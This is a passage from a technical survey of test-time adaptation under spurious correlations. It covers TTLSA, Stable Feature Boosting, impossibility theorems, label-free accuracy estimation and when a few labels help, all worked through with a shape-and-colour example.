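| CelebA | 80.8% (95.9%) | 87.4% (94.7%) | 87.1% (93.4%) | 84.7% (95.6%) |
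| Waterbirds | 85.8% (93.2%) | 88.0% (93.1%) | 88.9% (93.5%) | 88.4% (95.2%) |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% (82.7%) | 76.8% (81.2%) | 67.9% (72.2%) | 76.3% (82.6%) |
| CivilComments | 68.2% (88.0%) | 79.7% (84.5%) | 76.6% (79.6%) | 79.3% (85.0%) |

The two figures for TTLSA come from different versions of the model. The averages are for the full method, while the worst-group figures are for the network trained with logit adjustment, before any adaptation to the target. Sun and colleagues report the adapted models' worst-group accuracy in the appendix:

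| Dataset | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 84.7% | 51.3% |
| Waterbirds | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| MultiNLI | 76.3% | 63.8% |
| CivilComments | 79.3% | 74.9% |

Adaptation is meant to improve average accuracy, so it favours the pairs of label and non-causal feature that are common in the target data. Blond men are rare in both the training and test sets of CelebA, so when a man's hair colour is ambiguous, predicting that he isn't blond is usually right. But this makes the adapted model worse at recognising blond men. On Waterbirds, birds on the "wrong" background are much more common in the test set than in training, and adaptation improves both average and worst-group accuracy. Developers therefore have to decide whether average or worst-group accuracy matters more before using TTLSA.

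### Stable Feature Boosting

TTLSA needs labels for the nuisance factor. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) proposes Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), which needs several training environments instead. A feature is stable if the label probabilities given its value are the same in every environment, as they are for shape in the running example, and unstable if they change, as they do for colour. SFB uses a classifier based on stable features to train the model to use unstable ones in the target.

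In training, SFB splits the representation into a stable part and an unstable part. One penalty, which can be the one from IRM, encourages the predictions from the stable part to hold in every environment. Another encourages the two parts to be independent given the label. In the target, SFB does the following:

1. Use the stable classifier's predicted probabilities as pseudo-labels.
2. Train a new classifier to predict these pseudo-labels from the unstable part alone.
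3. Correct the new classifier's probabilities for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
4. Add the log-odds from the stable and unstable classifiers, and subtract the log-odds of the class frequencies so as not to count them twice.

The new classifier has to learn from the unstable part alone because the stable classifier already predicts its own pseudo-labels perfectly. If SFB trained the combined prediction on these pseudo-labels, it could fit them without any contribution from the unstable part.

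The correction in step 3 comes from a theorem for two classes, 0 and 1. Let X_U be the unstable part, and let ŷ be a pseudo-label drawn at random with the stable classifier's probabilities. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the probabilities that ŷ is right for examples of class 0 and class 1. If the stable part carries some information about the label, and the two parts are independent given the label, then ε₀ + ε₁ > 1 and

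P(y = 1 | X_U) = [P(ŷ = 1 | X_U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

Computing ε₀ and ε₁ does not require target labels. If the stable classifier is calibrated and p is the probability it assigns to class 1 on each input, ε₁ is the average of p² divided by the average of p.

In the running example, p is 75% or 25% depending on shape, so ε₀ and ε₁ are both 0.625. Target images with colour +1 receive the pseudo-label +1 with an average probability of 40%. Without the correction, colour would get a weight of −0.41, too small to outweigh shape's 1.10, and accuracy would stay at 75%. The correction changes the 40% to (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 10%, so colour gets its correct weight of −2.20 and accuracy rises to 90%.

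According to a second theorem, SFB approaches the best possible target classifier that uses both parts as the number of unlabelled target inputs grows. This requires the stable part to remain stable in the target and the new classifier to learn the pseudo-labels' probabilities correctly. The stable classifier need only be slightly better than chance, but the weaker it is, the more data SFB needs.

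### How well Stable Feature Boosting works

Eastwood and colleagues tested SFB on synthetic data with almost the same numbers as the running example. The stable feature matched the label 75% of the time. The unstable feature matched it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the target. Ordinary training reached 9.9% accuracy in the target, IRM 74.9% and SFB 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%.

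They also trained models on Colored MNIST and tested them with different associations between colour and label. In the table, self-training means updating every layer on the model's own pseudo-labels.

| Colour matches label at test | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 97.5% | 88.5% | 52.5% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary training, then self-training | 100.0% | 90.0% | 50.1% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
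| IRM | 70.6% | 70.3% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| IRM, then self-training | 99.6% | 89.4% | 63.5% | 87.2% | 98.2% |
| SFB | 100.0% | 90.5% | 69.2% | 88.7% | 98.9% |

Much of the gain seems to come from starting with a model that relies on shape, since self-training after IRM did nearly as well as SFB when colour was highly informative. This fits the earlier analysis of entropy minimisation, where the same update strengthened whichever feature the model already relied on. SFB's advantage is clearest when colour is uninformative. In that case, self-training lowered IRM's accuracy by more than six points, while SFB's accuracy stayed close to that of IRM without self-training.

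Tests of SFB's components suggest that the correction and calibration both help. When colour matched the label 10% of the time, one round of adaptation with neither reached 78.0% accuracy. Correcting for errors in the pseudo-labels raised this to 83.4%, and also calibrating the stable classifier raised it to 84.9%. Five rounds, each using the previous round's combined predictions as pseudo-labels, reached 88.7%, compared with 89.0% for adaptation with true target labels.

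In the Colored MNIST experiments, however, Eastwood and colleagues chose the training settings using labelled data from the test environment, a common practice they call "far from ideal".

Gains on real images were smaller. On PACS, where models train on three image styles and are tested on the fourth, adaptation raised SFB's accuracy by two to three points in every style. On sketches, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 71.8%, compared with 65.4% for ordinary training. On Camelyon17, SFB scored 90.3% and ordinary training scored 90.2%. A lower learning rate and early stopping had already raised ordinary training's accuracy there by about 20 points, far more than adaptation added.

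### When reweighting fails

**Dependent features.** The calculation for the running example and SFB's theorem require the features to be independent given the label. Suppose colour matches the label 50% of the time in the target, but the two features still agree in only 30% of images, less often than independence would predict. The calculation would again give a 10% match between colour and label. The resulting classifier would reverse colour and score 50%, compared with 75% if colour were removed.

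SFB did well (88.6%) on a second synthetic dataset where the raw features were dependent given the label, and Eastwood and colleagues take this as a sign that the method may tolerate some dependence. But in that dataset, whether the two raw features differ is independent of the stable feature given the label. The network received both features and could have learned to represent whether they differ, in which case its learned features were independent given the label. The PACS results are better evidence of tolerance, since there is no particular reason to expect such independence there.

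TTLSA allows the causal and nuisance features to depend on each other given the label, as long as that dependence is the same in the source and target distributions.

When only some training examples have nuisance labels, TTLSA can use a model trained on those examples to predict the rest. Sun and colleagues say that accuracy "barely drops" as more labels go missing, which is true of average accuracy on most of the datasets. But with about 94% of the labels missing, worst-group accuracy fell from 84.7% to 77.2% on CelebA and from 79.3% to 66.6% on CivilComments. The validation data also kept all their labels. TTLSA also has a problem if a pair of class and nuisance labels never occurs in the source data, because its formula divides by the pair's frequency there.

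**Small target samples.** In the running example, the estimate of b has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 64 target images and 4 points with 512. With 64 images, the estimate would exceed 25% in fewer than one sample in ten, and the classifier would then follow shape and lose only its advantage over removing colour. If colour were unrelated to the label, it would still look informative enough to follow in a few samples in a hundred, and accuracy in those cases would fall from 75% to 50%. The error in b also grows when the stable feature is weaker. It is twice the error in the measured agreement when shape is 75% reliable, and ten times that error when shape is 55% reliable.

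If the reliability of shape, the stable feature, changes in the target, the estimate for colour is wrong too, and agreement between the features can't reveal the mistake.

### Later extensions

Several newer methods relax one of these requirements. *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* (2023) presents CoPA, which models how common each label is for a given value of the nuisance factor, p(y | z), instead of the frequency of every pair. If p(x | y, z) is stable, predictions at a new site follow from

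p_new(y | x, z) ∝ p_new(y | z) · p_old(y | x, z) / p_old(y | z)

CoPA needs labelled examples from the new site to estimate p_new(y | z). In *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove the need for these labels by running EM on unlabelled inputs. Their method, Generalized Prevalence Adjustment (GPA), also handles continuous or high-dimensional nuisance factors, for which they consider TTLSA unsuitable. They report that GPA outperforms competing methods on real and synthetic data.

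GPA can also make predictions when the new site doesn't record the nuisance factor, but it then estimates only the overall class frequencies. These don't change in the running example, so GPA would keep the source classifier's 10% accuracy if it learned from the pooled source data and had no separate record of colour.

Other work concerns the EM estimate itself. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), EM with the kind of calibration that TTLSA uses was the best method in earlier comparisons of label-shift estimators. The paper reports that its own estimator consistently does better on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it tests changes in class frequencies there, not in a spurious correlation. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a class of shifts that combines label shift with covariate shift, and extends EM from estimating class frequencies to estimating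 the distribution of more general kinds of label. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) calls TTLSA's assumption "sparse joint shift" and presents it as one of several possible assumptions for target data that include z but not the label.

### Attributes a model should not use

Some people would object to reweighting even if it worked perfectly. When z is a patient's sex or race, the method deliberately makes the prediction depend on it. Two patients with equally ambiguous signs of disease could then get different diagnoses because one belongs to a group in which the disease is more common at that hospital. In some settings, the law or professional rules may forbid this.

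Sun and colleagues reply that people often want equal treatment so that a model will perform well in populations with very different compositions, and that adaptation can serve this goal. They also argue that if a representation reveals a patient's sex anyway, a model can use that information to adapt to a new population in ways that may benefit every group.

This answers an objection based on accuracy, but not one based on the principle that a decision should ignore the attribute. Sun and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons to avoid such information altogether. They say that anyone who uses it should check that the particular use is beneficial, and they warn that people could use methods like theirs as an excuse to downplay the dangers of misusing sensitive data. Their CelebA results show why the check is necessary, since adaptation kept average accuracy high while worst-group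 accuracy fell by 33 points.

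## What unlabelled data cannot settle

TTLSA and SFB can infer that colour now matches the label only 10% of the time because they assume that shape still matches it 75% of the time. The same target images fit other explanations equally well, including one in which shape is the unreliable feature. More unlabelled images can't rule out these explanations, so every adaptation method has to assume something about the shift.

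### Targets with identical images

Consider a second target that swaps the two figures, so that shape matches the label 10% of the time and colour 75%. The features are still independent given the label. (The arithmetic on the shape-and-colour example is original throughout this section, as are the estimates of how many labels a developer needs.)

| | Original target | Swapped target |
| --- | --- | --- |
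| Shape +1, colour +1 | 15% | 15% |
| Shape −1, colour −1 | 15% | 15% |
| Shape +1, colour −1 | 35% | 35% |
| Shape −1, colour +1 | 35% | 35% |
| Label matches both features, when they agree | 25% | 25% |
| Label matches shape, when they conflict | 96% | 4% |

An adaptation method can measure only the first four rows, which are identical for the two targets. When shape and colour agree, the best prediction in both targets is the opposite of what they indicate. When they conflict, the best prediction follows shape in the original target and colour in the swapped one, with odds of 27 to 1 in each case (0.75 × 0.90 against 0.25 × 0.10). Since the features conflict in 70% of images, the best classifiers for the two targets disagree on 70% of images.

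Many other target distributions produce the same distribution of unlabelled images. If shape matches the label with probability a and colour matches it with probability b, this happens whenever (2a − 1)(2b − 1) = −0.4.

Preferring the explanation that changes least from the source may not single out the original target, in which only colour changed, because there is also a target in which only shape changed. In that target, colour matches the label 85% of the time, as in the source, while shape matches it 21% of the time, down from 75%. The next table shows the accuracy of four simple rules in all three targets.

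| Rule | Original (shape 75%, colour 10%) | Swapped (shape 10%, colour 75%) | Only shape changed (shape 21%, colour 85%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow colour | 10% | 75% | 85% |
| Follow shape | 75% | 10% | 21% |
| Reverse colour | 90% | 25% | 15% |
| Reverse shape | 25% | 90% | 79% |

The source classifier follows colour, and Tent makes it more confident without changing its answers. Removing colour gives the second rule, and TTLSA and SFB produce the third rule if they treat shape as the stable feature. Each method does well on some targets and badly on others. On the last target, it is best not to adapt the source classifier.

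No method can do well in both the original and the swapped target. When an image's features conflict, any answer is as likely to be right in one target as wrong in the other, so a method's accuracies on these images add up to 100%. On the remaining 30% of images, it can get at most 75% right in each target. Its overall accuracies therefore add up to at most 115%, and it can't guarantee more than 57.5% in both. A method can reach 57.5% by tossing a coin whenever the features conflict.

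Labelled data from several training environments, which IRM and SFB use, can help a developer choose between the explanations by showing which association has changed before. But this assumes that the target differs from the training environments in the same way that those environments differ from one another.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version of this problem. Their learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and may use any algorithm. They consider three assumptions that researchers had used to justify adaptation:

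- **Covariate shift:** p(y | x) is the same in source and target.
- **Similar inputs:** the distributions of source and target inputs are close, by a measure that compares how often the inputs fall in regions where two of the available classifiers disagree.
- **A good joint classifier:** some available classifier has a low error on the source and the target together.

Earlier work had shown that the second and third assumptions together are enough, even for ordinary training on the source data. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift combined with only one of them is not enough. For any algorithm and any number of examples, some target meets both assumptions and yet the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of an error of at least 50% on it.

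The proof uses two targets that the learner can't tell apart. In an example with 1,000 points spaced evenly along a line, the source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. Each available classifier splits the line at one threshold. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each set, so the inputs are similar by the chosen measure. Covariate shift also holds, because no point is in both sets and so none can have a different label in each. The target labels could be all 0 or all 1, and every answer the learner gives is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%.

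In this construction, no classifier has low error on both source and target if the target labels are all 1. For the case where such a classifier exists but the source and target inputs differ, Ben-David and colleagues place the whole target in a small region that contains few source examples. A classifier can then be wrong throughout that region and still have low source error.

If the source data included every target input many times, the covariate shift assumption would determine the target labels. Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so this doesn't help in practice. The shape-and-colour example has only four possible inputs, but it violates covariate shift and the other two assumptions. The distance between the input distributions is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the lowest combined error of any classifier is 50% with the original target and 40% with the swapped one. A developer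 can estimate the distance from unlabelled inputs, but not the combined error.

The theorems are broader than the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues, which applies to methods that align representations when class frequencies differ between source and target. They are still worst-case results, so they don't imply that adaptation usually fails, only that its success depends on some further fact about the target.

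Ben-David and colleagues also show that giving more weight to source examples that resemble target inputs, a standard use of unlabelled inputs, can do great harm. Suppose source inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier must predict label 1 below some threshold and label 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, while the weighted method uses only examples above 0.9 and predicts label 1 for all of them.

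| True label of the target inputs | Error of ordinary training | Error after weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, as in the source | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

The training data and the unlabelled target inputs are the same in both rows.

Unlabelled inputs can still help under the right assumptions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) proves that, in some settings, a large unlabelled target sample reduces the number of labelled source examples the learner needs. It also shows that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

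### Estimating accuracy without labels

Detecting when a method fails is as hard as choosing the right one, as Garg and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without further assumptions, a developer can determine a classifier's target accuracy only if the source distribution and the unlabelled target inputs together determine p(y | x) in the target. Knowing p(y | x) would already be enough to build the best classifier.

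A rule that follows shape and a rule that follows colour give different answers only on images where the two features conflict. If someone could measure the accuracy of both rules, they would know which feature to follow on those images.

The source classifier's accuracy is 10%, 75% and 85% on the three targets. The unlabelled images are the same in all three, so an accuracy estimator that uses only those images must return the same number each time and will be wrong by at least 37.5 percentage points on at least one target.

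Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC):

1. On labelled source data that the model was not trained on, find the confidence threshold for which the share of examples below it equals the model's error rate.
2. Estimate the target error as the share of target inputs whose confidence is below the same threshold.

"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" reports that average thresholded confidence (ATC) was two to four times more accurate than earlier estimators across several image datasets and shifts. ATC assumes that the link between confidence and error stays roughly the same, which is plausible when damage to an image makes the model less certain.

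In the running example, the source error is 15%, and the model is less confident on the 32.5% of source images where the features conflict. ATC therefore counts 46% of these images as errors (if it breaks ties at random). Such images make up 70% of the target, so ATC estimates an error of 32%, or an accuracy of 68%. This estimate is close to the true accuracy of 75% in the swapped target, but far above the true accuracy of 10% in the original target.

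### Choosing settings in practice

Most adaptation methods have a learning rate, a number of steps and often a threshold, and the best values depend on the target. Developers can't measure accuracy on the target, so the same ambiguity affects these choices. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem with TTAB, a benchmark that runs about ten adaptation methods under common conditions on many kinds of shift.

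Choosing settings for test-time adaptation is extremely difficult, and bad choices reduced accuracy by as much as 64.4% over the grid of settings tested. One difficulty is that in online adaptation, a large update might improve predictions on the current batch but make the model worse on later ones, so a developer can't judge a setting one batch at a time.

They also found that the benefit of adaptation varies greatly with the quality of the original model, which makes it hard to compare methods tested on different networks. The running example is an extreme case of this dependence, because entropy minimisation reinforces whichever feature the classifier already uses.

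No method handled every common type of shift, even under the conditions most favourable to the algorithm. The tests included Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and changes in class frequencies, as well as the damaged images used for many methods' main results.

The later benchmark *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński, 2024) compared strategies for choosing settings without test labels. Each picks the setting with the best value of some substitute for accuracy. These worked reasonably well in most cases, but the only strategies that worked consistently used some supervision, either a few labelled test examples or the original training data. Only one adaptation method, which resets the model at every step, was robust to the choice of strategy.

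Published results can therefore be much better than those a user would get, especially when researchers chose the settings based on test scores, as they did for TACT.

### Equal entropy, different accuracy

The outcome can depend on chance even when the settings are fixed. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* includes five runs of DeYO that differ only in their random seed. Each run adapted a vision transformer to images with zoom blur, one image at a time.

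| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 3 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 4 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 5 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would give 34.6%, below the average of 38.4% across the five runs. The runs reached different solutions, with final parameters about half as far from one another as from their starting point. All five still scored higher than the unadapted network's 27.1%.

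DeYO's accuracy was unusually unstable on zoom blur. With this network, its standard deviation was 4.8 points on zoom blur and at most 1.7 on each of the other 14 kinds of damage. Tent, a simpler method, scored 49.1% on the same blurred images, higher than any of the five DeYO runs, although DeYO did better on average across all kinds of damage.

The paper's remedy is to adapt several copies of the normalisation parameters separately and combine their predictions, which makes the result depend less on the random seed. This raised accuracy on zoom blur to 47.2%, and to 54.8% when the method also pushed the copies' predictions apart. But all the copies start from the same source model and minimise entropy, so they may share its reliance on a non-causal feature. A combination can also contain both the right and the wrong answer, with no way to tell which is right. In the running example, giving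 equal weight to a classifier that follows shape and one that follows colour leaves every image on which they disagree undecided.

### What a few labels add

One label is almost enough to choose between the original and the swapped target, if the labelled image has conflicting features. The label favours the true target by 27 to 1 in 96% of cases, and the wrong one by the same odds in the other 4%. Choosing the classifier that the label supports gives an expected accuracy of 87.7%, whereas no method can guarantee more than 57.5% without labels. A majority vote over three such labels raises the expected accuracy to 89.8%, almost the maximum of 90%.

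Only labels for images whose features conflict can help identify which of these two targets is the true one, because the label probabilities are the same in both when the features agree. The source classifier is less confident on conflicting images, so asking for labels where it is uncertain would work well here.

That rule would work less well for telling the swapped target from the one in which only shape changed. In both targets, the label follows colour on about 95% of the images whose features conflict, so labelling those images gives almost no help in telling the targets apart. The useful images are the ones whose features agree, where the model is most confident. Each of their labels is also less informative, since a label that contradicts both features favours the swapped target by only about 2 to 1.

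Active test-time adaptation methods ask a person to label a few chosen inputs during use. *EviATTA* (Chen, George and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier versions for classification. SimATTA groups uncertain inputs into clusters and requests labels for inputs drawn from them. HiATTA looks for inputs that are both uncertain and varied, and also uses the labels to choose its settings. BiTTA asks only whether a prediction is right. With two classes, this is as informative as a full label, but with 1,000 classes, the answer "no" rules out only one.

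*EviATTA* itself is for medical image segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or lesion by classifying every pixel. Its developers argue that ordinary confidence is a poor guide to which images need labels, because models are often overconfident after a large shift. Their method works as follows:

1. Have the model output a distribution over possible class probabilities for each pixel, instead of a single set of probabilities.
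2. Split the uncertainty into two parts, one meant to reflect how unfamiliar the image is and the other how ambiguous the pixel is.
3. Choose the most unfamiliar images in the batch, and ask an expert to label a few ambiguous pixels in each. After each answer, update the outline before choosing the next pixel.
4. Train the model so that its outline with fewer labelled pixels resembles its outline with more. It learns only from pixels where the extra label made it more confident.

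They report consistent improvements over earlier methods on six medical datasets. However, both kinds of uncertainty come from the model's own outputs, so a model that confidently relies on a hospital's mark might not flag the images where that mark is misleading.

Labels also allow ordinary supervised methods, including last-layer retraining. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010) shows how to balance source and target errors when there are a few target labels. The best balance depends on how much the two distributions differ, how many examples come from each, and how complex the classifier is. With very few target labels, the source data are still worth using unless the shift is large.

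### Deciding when not to adapt

If a model already does well on the target data, adaptation can improve it only a little and may make it worse. In the few conditions where Tent lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the model was already doing well. Tent's average benefit in the tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha depended strongly on how badly the images were damaged.

| Severity | No adaptation | Tent |
| --- | --- | --- |
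| 1 | 86.9% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 81.4% |

Tent gained an average of 28 points on noisy images, but only 5 on images with effects such as snow and fog. A user could choose not to adapt when accuracy is already high, but would have to estimate that accuracy without labels. SPeaR approximates this by skipping batches with confident predictions, but under a spurious correlation that could leave a serious failure uncorrected.

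A small labelled sample is a more direct test, since a developer can run both versions of the model on it and keep the better one. The number of labels needed depends mainly on the size of the difference. Suppose two models differ in accuracy by 10.5 points, like the first two DeYO runs, and exactly one of them is right on 30% of images. With 100 labels, the better model would come out ahead about 97% of the time. To detect a loss of 1.14 points, as Tent caused on slightly brightened images, a developer would need roughly 1,500 labels, even if exactly one model were right on only 5% of images. A developer therefore needs relatively few labels to detect large failures, which matter more than small ones.

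This applies to average accuracy, but harm to a rare group is much harder to find with a random sample. Only about one in 100 CelebA photographs shows a blond man, so a random sample of 100 would almost certainly miss the harm that TTLSA did to the worst group. Finding it would require labelling examples from the rare groups, which means knowing in advance which groups to check.
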